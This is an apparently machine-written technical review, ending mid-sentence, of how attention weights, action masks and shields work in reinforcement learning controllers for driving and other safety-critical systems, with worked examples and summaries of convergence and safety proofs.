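# Attention weights and action masks in reinforcement learning for safety-critical control: what they explain and what they guarantee

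## Background: learned controllers, attention and forbidden actions

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Engineers have tried it on cars, traffic signals, power grids and industrial plant, where a bad action can injure people or wreck equipment. To make such controllers acceptable, they often add an attention layer, an action mask, or both. An attention layer is a part of the neural network that computes a weight for each object in the scene, and people read those weights as a record of what the controller took into account. An action mask is applied at the network's output and gives every forbidden action a probability of zero. The attention layer supports claims about why the controller acted (the car braked because of the lorry), while the mask supports claims about which rules it obeys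 (the car never pulls out in front of an approaching van). Either kind of claim can be true without the other, because a controller can follow every rule for reasons nobody understands or break a rule for reasons that are clear.

### Learning from reward

In a hypothetical example, a controller drives a car in the right-hand lane of a road with two lanes in its direction. A lorry is ahead in the same lane. In the left lane, a van is coming up from behind and a motorcycle is far ahead. Several times a second, the controller picks one of four actions: accelerate, hold speed, brake or change lane.

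The state is the situation in which the controller must choose an action. In *Social Attention for Autonomous Decision-Making in Dense Traffic*, Leurent and Mercat (2019) trained a simulated car to cross a junction and described every vehicle by its position, velocity and heading. Strictly, a controller works from an observation, which is the part of the state its sensors detect. A cyclist hidden behind a lorry is part of the state but not the observation.

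After each action the controller receives a reward, which is a single number. Leurent and Mercat gave 1 for driving at full speed, 0 otherwise and −5 for a collision. What the controller learns to maximise is the return, the sum of rewards from now on, with later ones counting for less:

Gₜ = rₜ + γ rₜ₊₁ + γ² rₜ₊₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a car that drives at full speed for two steps and crashes on the third has a return of 1 + 0.9 − 4.05 = −2.15. A car that drives slowly throughout has a higher return of 0.

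The policy is the learned function that maps what the controller observes to a probability for each action, or to an action directly. In most current work it is a neural network. Its last layer produces one raw score per action, called a logit, and an operation called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. One large family of training methods then adjusts the network's parameters along the policy gradient, which Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, write in this form:

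∇J = E[ Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) · Gₜ ]

J is the expected return, and π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the policy gave to the action it took at time t. ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) is the direction to change the parameters in to make that action more probable. Gₜ scales that change, and reverses it when negative. E is the average over many runs. The policy therefore becomes more likely to repeat actions that preceded good returns and less likely to repeat those that preceded bad ones.

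The formula has no term for rules. If the car cuts in front of the van ten times without consequence, the policy becomes more inclined to cut in. The same is true of the other large family of methods, which includes Leurent and Mercat's controller. In these methods, the network estimates the return of each action and the controller takes the action with the highest estimate.

A controller that learns by trial and error also makes mistakes while it learns. In *Emergency Preemption Without Online Exploration*, Su, Deng and Sun (2026) study traffic signals that clear a path for ambulances. They point out that the usual algorithms need millions of exploratory steps, which would be unacceptable at real junctions with ambulances waiting. They instead learn from a stored dataset generated in a simulator.

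### Why safety-critical control makes two demands

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) sorts methods by the strength of their safety guarantees. Methods with soft constraints include safety in the training objective, for instance as a negative reward. The policy usually becomes safer with training, but its safety is not guaranteed. Probabilistic methods use a statistical model to restrict the controller, but still occasionally allow an unsafe action. Methods with hard guarantees rule out unsafe actions during both training and use, provided that a model of the system covers everything relevant to safety. Krasowski and colleagues hold that driving, human-robot collaboration and energy grids need hard guarantees because a failure there can be disastrous.

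Practical self-driving systems still mostly choose manoeuvres with finite state machines, which are hand-written tables of driving modes and the conditions for switching between them. In *Demystifying Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Autonomous Vehicle Decision-Making*, Wan, Li and Kusari (2024) attribute this to the opacity of learned policies. They argue that a decision-maker people can explain is preferable for a car, even if it performs worse than one they cannot explain. Their diagnosis is common, but it is not a measured result.

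Regulators have started to write both demands into one text. In June 2026 a United Nations forum approved what UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) described as the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. Manufacturers must demonstrate compliance with traffic rules, and each vehicle must carry a data store that keeps safety-relevant data for oversight. According to the article, the rules were expected to take effect in about a month. But under the formal notice that the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July, the draft regulation on approving such vehicles counts as adopted only if no more than a fifth of the treaty's parties object within six months. It was therefore not yet in force at the start of December 2026. A data store also gives only a limited account of a decision, since it can show where the van was and that the car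 pulled out anyway, but not why the policy selected that action.

### What an attention layer computes

Attention layers entered driving controllers mainly because they can handle any number of vehicles in any order. The number of nearby vehicles changes constantly, and the order in which a program lists them is arbitrary, but an ordinary network needs an input of fixed length and treats the first slot differently from the second. Leurent and Mercat chose attention for this reason. A further attraction was that the weights could be drawn as lines on a picture of the junction.

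The network first turns each vehicle's description into a list of numbers, a vector. From the car's own vector it computes a query. From every vehicle's vector, the car's own included, it computes a key and a value. With the query as a one-row matrix Q, and the keys and values stacked as the rows of K and V, the layer computes

output = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

QKᵀ takes the dot product of the query with each key and yields one score per vehicle, which is high when the two vectors point the same way. Dividing by √d, where d is the number of entries in each query and key vector, stops the scores from spreading out merely because the vectors have many entries. Softmax then turns the scores into attention weights, which lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. Multiplying these weights by V gives the weighted average of the value vectors.

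In the invented car example, suppose that d is 4 and that the products of query and key are 4 for the lorry, 2 for the van, and 0 for both the motorcycle and the car itself. Dividing by √4 = 2 gives 2, 1, 0 and 0, and softmax turns these into weights of about 0.61, 0.22, 0.08 and 0.08. The layer's output is 0.61 times the lorry's value vector, plus 0.22 times the van's, plus 0.08 times each of the other two. Later layers convert this sum into the four logits.

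Leurent and Mercat's network has two attention heads, each with its own queries, keys and values. Every decision therefore comes with two sets of weights, and showing them in a single picture requires choosing one head or merging the two. The network also adds the car's own vector back in after the attention layer, so information about the car can reach the decision by a route that the weights do not cover.

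Wan and colleagues use nearly the same layer for motorway driving, with the car and up to six neighbours: the vehicle ahead and the vehicle behind in its own lane and each adjacent lane. They interpret high weights in the usual way, as marking the inputs that are important and "decisive in generating the policy". The formula alone supports only the weaker claim that an attention weight is one vehicle's share in a blend of the vehicles' content. How much the blend affects the decision depends on that content and on the layers that follow.

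### What an action mask does

Action masks became common in game-playing programs as a way to improve efficiency. Huang and Ontañón give the example of the video game Dota 2, which has a full list of 1,837,080 actions, most of them invalid at any given moment. A program that tried them at random would waste nearly all its time. The game engine discards invalid moves, so they cannot happen, but a car can physically make a forbidden lane change. A car's mask has to prevent that action itself, so errors in its list matter much more.

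An action mask lists the actions permitted in the current state and gives every other action probability zero. Suppose the invented car may not change lane while a vehicle is approaching close behind in the left lane. The van triggers this rule, so before softmax the program overwrites the logit for the lane change with a huge negative number. Huang and Ontañón use minus one hundred million as their example.

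| Action | Logit | Probability without mask | Logit after masking | Probability with mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | 2 | 0.24 | 2 | 0.67 |
| Hold speed | 1 | 0.09 | 1 | 0.24 |
| Brake | 0 | 0.03 | 0 | 0.09 |
| Change lane | 3 | 0.64 | −100,000,000 | 0 |

The mask removes the lane change, which had been by far the most probable action. The remaining actions keep their relative probabilities, so accelerating is about 2.7 times as probable as holding speed in both columns. Krasowski and colleagues instead multiply each probability by 1 or 0 and divide by the sum of the results, which gives the same numbers. For a controller that estimates returns, the mask removes the forbidden actions before the controller looks for the highest estimate.

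The most likely action is now to accelerate towards the lorry. The zero in the last row applies only to lane changes, so if the gap is too short to accelerate, someone must have written another rule to prevent it.

The main alternative to a mask during training is an invalid-action penalty, a negative reward that discourages a forbidden action but leaves it possible. If penalties lowered the logit for the lane change from 3 to −4 and left the others unchanged, the probability of a lane change would be about 0.0016. A controller that sampled actions from these probabilities ten times a second would pull out in front of a van about once per minute spent in that situation. The mask also changes what the policy learns, because it alters the probabilities that enter the gradient.

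Masks of this kind require a short list of actions. Wan and colleagues' controller outputs a throttle setting and a steering angle, which vary continuously, so there is no list from which to remove unsafe actions. For continuous actions, Krasowski and colleagues propose mapping the whole range onto a smaller safe one. Another option is to let the policy choose freely and then correct an unsafe action, either by replacing it with a safe one or by moving it to the nearest safe one. This protects the system equally well if the safety check is sound, but the vehicle may then take a different action from the one the policy chose.

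### Masks and attention under other names

"Mask" has a second, unrelated meaning in transformers, which are networks built from attention layers. Su and colleagues' traffic-signal controller is a transformer that reads a sequence of past observations and actions. During training the whole recorded sequence is available, so a network that could look ahead would learn to copy the answer from later steps. A causal mask prevents this by adding minus infinity to the attention score of every later position, so that softmax gives those positions a weight of zero.

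A causal mask uses the same arithmetic as an action mask but has a different effect. It hides inputs from the network but removes no outputs, so the controller can still select any of the four signal phases at a junction, safe or not. Describing a controller as "masked" is therefore not evidence of a safety rule unless the reader knows which mask the writer means.

The word "attention" is also used loosely. It can refer to a saliency map, which gives each input a score after training and can be made for a network that has no attention layer. Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe three families of method and call the resulting profiles the agent's "attention". Gradient methods calculate how sensitive the output is to a tiny change in each input. Perturbation methods alter an input and observe how the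 output changes. Relevance propagation starts from the output score and distributes all of it backwards, layer by layer, to the inputs. Saulières (2025), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, reviews more than 250 papers and reports that researchers have not agreed on how to classify the methods.

In the invented car, the attention weights of 0.61 for the lorry and 0.22 for the van apply to the whole scene, and the same weights feed all four logits. A saliency map, by contrast, is specific to one output. "Brake" and "change lane" have separate maps, and the van may matter a great deal to one output and hardly at all to the other. Beylier and colleagues note that there is no ground truth to check saliency maps against, and that different methods can produce different maps of the same network. Evidence about attention weights does not apply to saliency maps, or vice versa.

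### Faithful and plausible explanations

Any of these scores can look right but be wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the model's output. They wrote about language-processing models, but the distinction applies equally to controllers. Suppose a car brakes and its display highlights a lorry. A driving instructor would find that explanation plausible. If the network actually brakes whenever a van appears in the left lane, the explanation is unfaithful, and the instructor has no way of telling.

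Jacovi and Goldberg say a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because people act on it. They conclude that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement, because a person who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would not have needed the explanation. They give the same warning about experiments in which explanations help people perform a task. In their made-up example, a system highlights random meaningful words when its answer is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the better-looking highlights and perform better, although the highlights are unrelated to how the system reached its answer.

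They treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that needs the same testing as any other, even for attention, which is part of the network's own computation. An explanation is shorter than the process it describes and must lose something, so they do not ask for perfect faithfulness. They would have researchers measure how faithful a method is, for which model and on which inputs.

That measurement remains unsettled. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, notes that nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so researchers use proxies that rest on different assumptions and give results that vary with the task and the model. Control has one advantage over text, because a traffic scene consists of separate objects. In a simulator, researchers can delete a van, hold everything else fixed and run the network again. This removal test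 shows whether the van affects the network's output, without relying on anyone's judgment of whether the explanation looks right.

### From simulation to routine operation

The strength of a result also depends on where the controller ran. In simulation, a program computes the consequences of the policy's actions. Leurent and Mercat used the same simulator as Wan and colleagues, in which the other cars follow fixed formulas for keeping their distance and giving way. Su and colleagues' simulator treats traffic as a flow, with no individual drivers apart from the ambulance, and its signals change instantly with no amber phase. A mask that works in simulation has been tested only against situations the program can generate. Most of the evidence comes from simulation. Krasowski and colleagues found 47 studies of reinforcement learning with hard safety guarantees. Their overview marks only a handful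 as physical experiments, and none of those used action masking.

The next step is shadow running, in which the learned policy receives live data from the real system while something else stays in control. As Microsoft describes the practice for machine-learning models in general, every model receives all the data and the system logs every output, but it passes on only one model's output. Engineers can see how a learned controller responds to real sensors and real traffic, and whether it would have proposed a forbidden action, but not what would have happened next, because the traffic was responding to whatever was actually driving. Some engineers also use "shadow mode" for schemes in which the learned policy gradually takes over the situations it handles best, though these stop being shadow running in the strict sense once the policy first takes control.

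In a supervised pilot, the policy's actions take effect on a limited set of roads or machines, with a person or a conventional controller ready to step in. The results depend on both the policy and its supervisor, so the supervisor may deserve much of the credit for a clean record. In routine operation, nobody stands ready to correct each decision, and the controller encounters worn sensors, roadworks and other conditions its designers left out. The UN's rules for driverless vehicles cover much of this range. UN News reports that manufacturers must make their case through simulation, track testing and real-world trials, and must keep monitoring and reporting performance once the vehicles are on the road.

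## What is proved about training with an action mask

Policy gradient methods assume that the policy being trained chose the actions in the training data, but a mask changes that policy's probabilities from outside. Huang and Ontañón proved that the method still works if the learning step also uses the masked probabilities. More recent work examines how training without a mask can make a useful action improbable before the controller needs it. Separate proofs cover controllers that estimate returns. These results all concern learning, and none shows that a controller is safe.

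### The gradient of a masked policy

Huang and Ontañón treat the mask as one more layer of the network. In any given state, this layer leaves each permitted action's logit unchanged and replaces each forbidden action's logit with a constant M, such as minus one hundred million. The identity and constant functions are both differentiable, and so is softmax, so the masked policy π′ is differentiable in the network's parameters, as the policy gradient theorem requires. The gradient of the masked policy's expected return is therefore the usual formula with π′ in place of π. The mask may change abruptly from one state to the next, as it does when the van comes within range, but π′ is still differentiable because we differentiate with respect to the parameters and hold the state fixed.

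Their example has one state and four actions, a₀ to a₃. Every action earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode. All four logits are 1, so each action has a probability of 0.25. Under softmax, the derivative of log π(a) with respect to the logit of action i is 1 − π(i) if i is the action taken, and −π(i) otherwise. (The general formula in the paper has a wrong index in the second case, but this makes no difference when the logits are equal.) Suppose the program takes a₀, and compare the gradient with and without a mask on a₂:

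| Action | Probability without mask | Gradient without mask | Probability with mask | Gradient with mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₀ (taken) | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| a₁ | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.33 | −0.33 |
| a₂ (forbidden) | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| a₃ | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.33 | −0.33 |

The gradient for a₂ is zero because the mask stops the network's logit for a₂ from affecting the output. The network therefore learns nothing about a₂ in that state, including that it is forbidden. The raw logit stays at 1 unless updates in other states change it through shared parameters.

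The proof works for any constant M. If M were 0, the gradient would still be correct for the resulting policy, but that policy would choose a₂ about 11% of the time. Setting M to minus one hundred million makes a₂ impossible because the exponential of M is so small that a computer rounds it to exactly zero.

A correct gradient does not guarantee that training converges. *Reinforcement Learning When All Actions are Not Always Available* (Chandak, Theocharous and colleagues, 2019) studies problems where the set of available actions varies at random, as when a road closes or an actuator fails. A mask that follows a fixed rule is a special case. The paper proves that gradient ascent drives the gradient to zero with probability one if the policy is differentiable, the gradient does not change too sharply as the parameters change, and the learning rates shrink neither too fast nor too slowly. Where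 the gradient is zero, no small change improves the policy, but a very different policy might still be better.

Training also cannot recover anything that the mask rules out. *EF1-Constrained Nash Social Welfare with Identical Additive Valuations* (2026) gives an example from fair division, where a program hands out goods one at a time and a mask keeps the division fair after every step. Two people with identical tastes are to share five goods worth 3, 3, 2, 2 and 2. The best division gives one person both 3s and the other all the 2s, for 6 each. But the program would have to give both 3s to the same person before the other has anything, and the mask forbids that. The best division the mask allows is 7 and 5. A mask on a vehicle could likewise block a manoeuvre that looks bad halfway through but ends well.

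These proofs concern the exact gradient, which training software only approximates. The exact gradient of the discounted return multiplies the contribution of step t by γᵗ, but the formula that Huang and Ontañón start from omits this factor, as do many widely used programs. *Analysis of On-policy Policy Gradient Methods under the Distribution Mismatch* (2025) points out that the omission biases the updates, so guarantees for exact gradient ascent do not directly apply. Such programs often work well anyway, and the mismatch between the proofs and the software exists with or without a mask.

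### Naive masking

Programmers can easily apply the mask when the program acts and forget it when the program learns. In what Huang and Ontañón call naive invalid action masking, the program samples actions from the masked policy π′ but updates with the gradient of log π, where π is the unmasked policy.

The four-action example shows why the masked and naive gradients disagree. Every action earns 1, so all policies are equally good and a correct gradient must average to zero. The masked gradient does, since each permitted action gets 0.67 one time in three and −0.33 two times in three. The naive gradient averages about 0.08 for each permitted action and −0.25 for a₂. It lowers the logit of a₂, which the program never tried, because the other actions earned positive returns, and it would raise that logit if every reward were −1.

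Most programs reduce this error as a side effect of subtracting a baseline, an estimate of the average return from that state, from each return. With an exact baseline, the spurious push on a₂ averages to zero, so the naive and masked updates agree on average. But the program has to learn the baseline, which is usually wrong early in training. Subtracting a baseline may be part of why naive masking can still produce a working policy, although Huang and Ontañón measured unusually large jumps between its successive policies.

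Another mistake, in proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm that Huang and Ontañón used, is to apply the mask when the program acts but not when it learns. PPO learns from each batch of data several times. To track how far the policy has moved, it divides an action's current probability by its probability when the program acted, and it limits the updates when this ratio leaves a band, typically 0.8 to 1.2. In the invented car, the probability of accelerating was 0.67 with the mask and 0.24 without it. A program that stored the first number and later computed the second would get a ratio of 0.36 before the network had changed. It would then stop learning from the cases in which accelerating turned out badly, because the low ratio would wrongly indicate that accelerating had already been discouraged enough. The remedy is to apply the same mask both times, as the program in *EF1-Constrained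 Nash Social Welfare with Identical Additive Valuations* does.

### How training without a mask suppresses useful actions

Huang and Ontañón's proof shows that masking leaves the gradient valid, but it does not explain why training without a mask often goes worse. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues, 2026) identifies one mechanism. In its example, a game has a corridor with a staircase at the far end, and the action "descend" works only on the staircase. A program that tries to descend in the corridor wastes a turn, so training makes descending less probable. Because the network uses the same parameters in every state, descending also becomes less probable on the staircase, which the program has not yet reached. For a car, stopping on the hard shoulder might be a similar action, since it is wrong almost everywhere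 but essential after a burst tyre.

The theorem is about an action a and a state s\* that the program has not yet visited. The action is permitted at s\* but was forbidden in every state visited so far, and all n actions start out equally probable. The theorem assumes that logits are linear in shared features, so the logit of a in state s is φ(s)·w_a. Here φ(s) is a list of numbers describing the state, and w_a is a list of weights used only for action a. In a neural network, φ(s) is the output of the last layer before the logits. Two conditions must also hold throughout.

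**Dominance gap.** In every visited state, the expected return of *a* is lower than that of the best permitted action by some positive margin. This can hold without a penalty for invalid actions. In Craftax, a survival game that Zabounidis and colleagues used for testing, an invalid action does nothing and earns nothing, which is already worse than doing something useful.

**Feature alignment** requires that φ(s\*)·E[c(s) φ(s)] > 0, where E is the average over visited states and c(s) = π(a | s) × |A(s, a)|. The advantage A(s, a) is how much better or worse a is than the policy's average action in s. Roughly, the features of s\* must overlap with those of the states where a did badly. This is a weak requirement. Many networks use rectified units, whose output is never negative. If the last layer uses them, the product cannot be negative, and it is zero only if s\* shares no active unit with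 any visited state.

The proof then takes three steps. With a learning rate of η, training step τ lowers the logit of a at s\* by

κ_τ = η φ(s\*)·E[c_τ(s) φ(s)]

which is positive because of feature alignment. After T steps the total reduction is K_T, the sum of all the κ_τ. Next, the changes to the n logits in a state always add up to zero under softmax, so whatever a loses, the other actions gain. Because the exponential function is convex, the exponentials of those n changes must then add up to at least n. Softmax divides by that sum, which gives the bound:

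π_T(a | s\*) ≤ e^(−K_T) / n

For a small numerical case, take four actions and a learning rate of 0.1. Let the product of φ(s\*) with the features of each visited state be 0.8, and let a have a probability of 0.25 and an advantage of −1 in all of those states. Then c is 0.25 and κ is 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.02. If κ stayed at that value, the bound would fall as follows:

| Training steps T | K_T | Upper bound on π(a given s\*) |
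|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 2 | 0.034 |
| 250 | 5 | 0.0017 |
| 500 | 10 | 0.000011 |

After 500 steps, a program that finally reached s\* would choose the action it needed at most once in about 88,000 visits.

κ shrinks during training because c contains the probability of a in the visited states, which training lowers. Once that probability has dropped from 0.25 to 0.025, κ is 0.002, and the next hundred steps add at most 0.2 to K_T, compared with up to 2 for the first hundred. Zabounidis and colleagues describe suppression as growing exponentially with training steps, but the theorem only shows that the bound is exponential in K_T. Under plain gradient ascent, K_T grows more and more slowly, so suppression does occur, but more slowly than their wording suggests. Training programs that rescale their updates may cancel some of this slowdown.

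Entropy regularization, the usual defence against collapsing probabilities, adds a bonus to the objective of β times the policy's entropy, a measure of how evenly the policy spreads its probability. Zabounidis and colleagues show that, with this bonus, the final probability of a at s\* is at least exp(−r_max / (β(1 − γ))), where r_max is the largest reward. This floor is too low to offer protection in practice. They trained two of their three networks with β = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, which gives a floor of e^(−10,000), or about 10^(−4,343), if the largest reward is 1. Raising the floor to one in a thousand would require a β of about 14.5, and a bonus of that size would outweigh the reward.

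The derivation of the floor also seems to have a gap. It relies on the entropy bonus to raise the action's probability again at s\*, but the program receives that bonus only in states it visits, and by assumption it has not visited s\*. The bonus also doesn't help at the start of training, when all actions are equally probable and entropy is already at its maximum.

A mask prevents the suppression because the forbidden action contributes nothing to the gradient in the states where it is forbidden, so w_a does not change. But the action can still become less probable at s\* if training raises the logits of other actions. If training has raised the logit of some permitted action by 3 in every state, that action will be about 20 times as probable at s\* as the action needed there.

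The dominance gap is the main condition to worry about in safety-critical control, because a forbidden action is useless in the test games but may be advantageous on a road. Pulling out in front of the van gets the car past the lorry, usually without hurting anyone. If this earns more reward on average than staying behind the lorry, the gap has the opposite sign and training without a mask makes the manoeuvre more probable. The theorem does not cover this case, but the case is a strong reason to use a mask.

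The theorem also assumes that the features φ stay fixed, but a real network changes them as it learns, as Zabounidis and colleagues acknowledge. Their evidence that the mechanism operates in deep networks comes from experiments in which rarely permitted actions became much less probable without a mask.

### Controllers that estimate returns

Q-learning belongs to the other large family of methods, which has its own proofs. It keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each step it moves that estimate towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′), which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state s′. The mask must restrict both the choice of action in s and the maximum in this formula, which should cover only actions permitted in s′. Krasowski and colleagues restrict both when they describe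 masking for deep Q-networks, which use a neural network to estimate Q.

*Planning and Learning with Stochastic Action Sets* (Boutilier, Cohen and colleagues, 2018) gives a small example of what goes wrong when a program masks only its choices and not its value estimates. In the first of two states, Stay and Go each earn 0.5, and Go leads to the second state. There, Up earns 1, Down earns 0, and both lead back. Suppose Up is never available. The program still values the second state as if it could take Up, so it keeps going there, has to take Down, and averages 0.25 per step instead of the 0.5 it would earn by staying. A car with this fault would break no rule, but it would drive up close behind a lorry as if it could change lanes, even though the mask blocks the lane change.

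Boutilier and colleagues proved that Q-learning with the restricted maximum converges with probability one to the best values achievable with the available actions. The proof requires bounded rewards, learning rates that shrink suitably, and a program that keeps trying every available action in every state. Availability may be random but may depend only on the current state. *RECREG* (2026) contains a similar result for safety restrictions. Each application of the restricted update multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so the estimates converge to a single solution, the best return possible within the restriction. If the program is also learning the safe set, the result holds only in the limit, as that set stabilizes. *Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning with Viability-Based Action Shielding for Hypersonic Longitudinal Flight* (2026) uses the same restricted update for a simulated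 aircraft, so that high estimates for infeasible actions do not spread to earlier states.

The convergence proof for Q-learning assumes a table with a separate entry for every state and action, which neural networks don't have. Chandak and colleagues constructed a case without such a table in which the restricted update diverges. It has two states and two actions, and every reward is 0, so every correct value is 0. The estimates for the action "right" are θ in the left state and 2θ in the right state, with θ starting at −5. The program learns repeatedly from one move to the right, after which only "right" is available. Without discounting, each update pulls θ towards 2θ. At a learning rate of 0.1, θ goes from −5 to −5.5 to −6.05 and passes −500 within fifty updates. With discounting, θ still diverges, but more slowly, if γ is above 0.5. If the maximum also includes the unavailable action,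 whose estimate is higher, θ settles at −4, which is still wrong. The example is artificial, since real training does not replay a single move forever, but it shows that the guarantee for tables does not extend to deep Q-networks.

*Strategy Masking* (Keane, Keyser and Kedziora, 2025) also contains a sound convergence proof, but the proof does not apply to action masks. Zabounidis and colleagues cite the paper for an analysis of masking in value-based methods, but its masks are weights on parts of the reward, such as the part that a card-playing program earns by lying. Setting that weight to zero removes the incentive to lie but leaves every action available.

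### What the proofs assume about the mask

All the proofs about action masks take the list of permitted actions as given, so they don't show that the list is right. Huang and Ontañón's argument holds equally well for a mask that forbids pulling out in front of a van and for one that forbids braking.

Boutilier et al. and Chandak et al. also assume that at least one action is always available. Huang and Ontañón's method is dangerous when that is false. If the mask forbids all four actions, every logit becomes minus one hundred million. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, which are now zero, so each forbidden action gets a probability of 0.25. The program raises no error and picks one at random. To prevent this, the designer has to supply a pre-approved fallback action for when the mask permits nothing.

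Sometimes nobody can specify the mask in advance, and the program has to discover it. Reboul, Croissant and Halconruy (2026), in *Confessions of a Masked MDP*, distinguish this case from learning with a known mask, which is statistically no different from ordinary reinforcement learning. When the mask is unknown, the program must try actions to find out whether they are valid, and in their model an invalid action ends the episode. They assume very favourable conditions, in which each attempt reveals without error a score that depends linearly on d known features. A program that never repeats an avoidable mistake then makes at most d mistakes. But they also prove that there are problems on which every algorithm loses reward in proportion to d, and d can be as large as the number of state-action pairs if the features in one case reveal nothing about another. Their motivating example is engineering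 design, where a mistake means one failed simulation, whereas a car that learned its mask this way on the road would make its mistakes in traffic.

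## Where masks come from and what their guarantees rest on

Engineers write a mask's list of permitted actions by hand, compute it from a model of the vehicle and its surroundings, or train a network to predict it. The strongest lists rule out collisions as long as other drivers stay within stated limits, while the weakest only make violations rarer. All of them depend on assumptions that the mask cannot check.

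### Hand-written rules

The simplest mask is a rule in which a programmer directly specifies the permitted actions. Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon (2025), in *Action Space Reduction Strategies for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving*, trained a simulated car whose actions are pairs of a steering value and a throttle value. In one version, 21 steering values from −1 to 1 and two throttle settings give 42 actions. At each step, the mask permits only steering values within two places of the current one, each with either throttle setting. When the wheels point straight ahead, this leaves 10 actions, with steering from −0.2 to 0.2.

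This mask guarantees that the steering never changes by more than 0.2 in one step. It doesn't guarantee that the car will avoid collisions, because its calculation leaves out other vehicles and the action list doesn't include braking. Other hand-written masks encode traffic rules. Delavari and colleagues describe one that blocks overtaking on the right and cutting in front of faster traffic. Such a mask guarantees that the car follows the rule as written, but following the rule may not prevent a crash, especially if the rule covers only the next moment.

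### Why a mask must look ahead

Suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h). The lorry has broken down 42 metres ahead, and the van still blocks the left lane. The car chooses an action every 0.2 seconds and can brake at 5 m/s² or accelerate at 2 m/s².

A natural rule, forbidding any action that causes a collision before the next choice, can act too late to prevent a crash. At first it allows the car to accelerate, hold its speed or brake, because none of these actions covers much more than 4 metres in 0.2 seconds. If the car holds its speed for ten steps, the lorry is 2 metres away, and the mask forbids every action because even full braking would cover 3.9 metres before the next choice. The crash has been unavoidable since the first of those ten steps.

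A car at speed v that brakes at rate b needs v²/(2b) metres to stop, which is 40 metres here. The mask should therefore check whether the gap after each action is still at least as long as the braking distance:

| Action | Speed after 0.2 s (m/s) | Gap after 0.2 s (m) | Braking distance from that speed (m) | Next-step rule | Look-ahead rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | 20.4 | 38.0 | 41.6 | permitted | forbidden |
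| Hold speed | 20.0 | 38.0 | 40.0 | permitted | forbidden |
| Brake | 19.0 | 38.1 | 36.1 | permitted | permitted |

The states that pass this check form an invariant safe set. Every state in the set obeys the safety rule and has at least one action that is certain to lead to another state in the set, whatever the surroundings do within the assumed limits. Krasowski and colleagues prove by induction that a system starting in a verified state can remain safe to the end of the run, because a verified action leads only to safe states that also have a verified action. The only error the check may make is to reject a safe action.

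Searching every possible future is impractical. Isele, Nakhaei and Fujimura (2019) point out in *Safe Reinforcement Learning on Autonomous Vehicles* that the work grows exponentially with the number of steps. If three vehicles have four actions each, there are 64 combinations per step and about 10¹⁸ sequences over ten steps. An invariant safe set replaces this search with a test of the next state.

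### Fallback actions

For the car behind the lorry, the fallback action is full braking. It always passes the check while the car is inside the invariant safe set, so the mask always allows at least one action there.

Most systems have no formula as simple as the braking distance. Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, instead define the set using a backup policy. They start from a small base set in which a simple controller provably keeps the system safe forever. From any other state, the program simulates the backup policy and includes the state in the larger set if the policy reaches the base set within a fixed time without breaking the rule on the way. The backup policy can be a neural network with no proven guarantees, because the simulation checks whether it works from the current state.

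A controller can also fall back on the last plan it verified. Krasowski and colleagues describe a scheme that verifies a sequence of actions ending in a safe terminal set, but executes only the first action. If it finds no new safe sequence at the next step, it continues with the rest of the old one.

Fallback actions are less reliable once the system has left the invariant safe set. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, *Communications of the ACM*, 2025) suggests a predefined action such as braking or landing, or else the least risky action available. Either may reduce the damage, but outside the set no action is certain to prevent a violation.

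### Predicting every position another vehicle could reach

*Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Lane Changing Using Set-Based Prediction* (Krasowski, Wang and Althoff) masks lane changes using set-based prediction, which accounts for all the ways a nearby driver might speed up or brake. For each nearby vehicle, the program computes the set of places the vehicle could occupy. It forbids an action if the car's planned motion overlaps any of these sets. If no safe action is left, a verified fail-safe controller takes over.

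Suppose the van is 30 metres behind the car at 25 m/s, and the designer assumes it can accelerate at up to 2 m/s² and brake at up to 8 m/s². In two seconds the van could travel anywhere from 34 to 54 metres. If the car moved into the left lane at 20 m/s, it would by then be 70 metres from the van's starting point, safely ahead. In four seconds the van could travel anywhere from 39 to 116 metres, and the car would be at 110 metres. That range includes the car's position, so the mask forbids the lane change, which a check covering only the first two seconds would have permitted.

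The guarantee is that no collision happens within the prediction horizon as long as every vehicle stays within the assumed limits. It extends beyond the horizon only if each planned motion ends in an invariant safe set. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving using Invariably Safe Braking Sets*, Krasowski, Zhang and Althoff base their mask for lane changes and junction crossings on such sets.

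A mask that allowed only actions that are safe in the worst case would forbid almost everything, since a driver behind can always choose to ram the car. Krasowski and colleagues note that designers therefore often settle for legal or passive safety, which guarantees that the car will not cause a collision but allows for unavoidable collisions that others cause.

### Shields from a formal model

A shield is a runtime component that blocks or replaces unsafe actions, and engineers usually compute it from a formal model of the system. Könighofer and colleagues treat this computation as a game between the controller and its surroundings. The engineer divides the world into a finite number of states, marks the unsafe ones, and lists the moves available to each side. An algorithm then works backwards:

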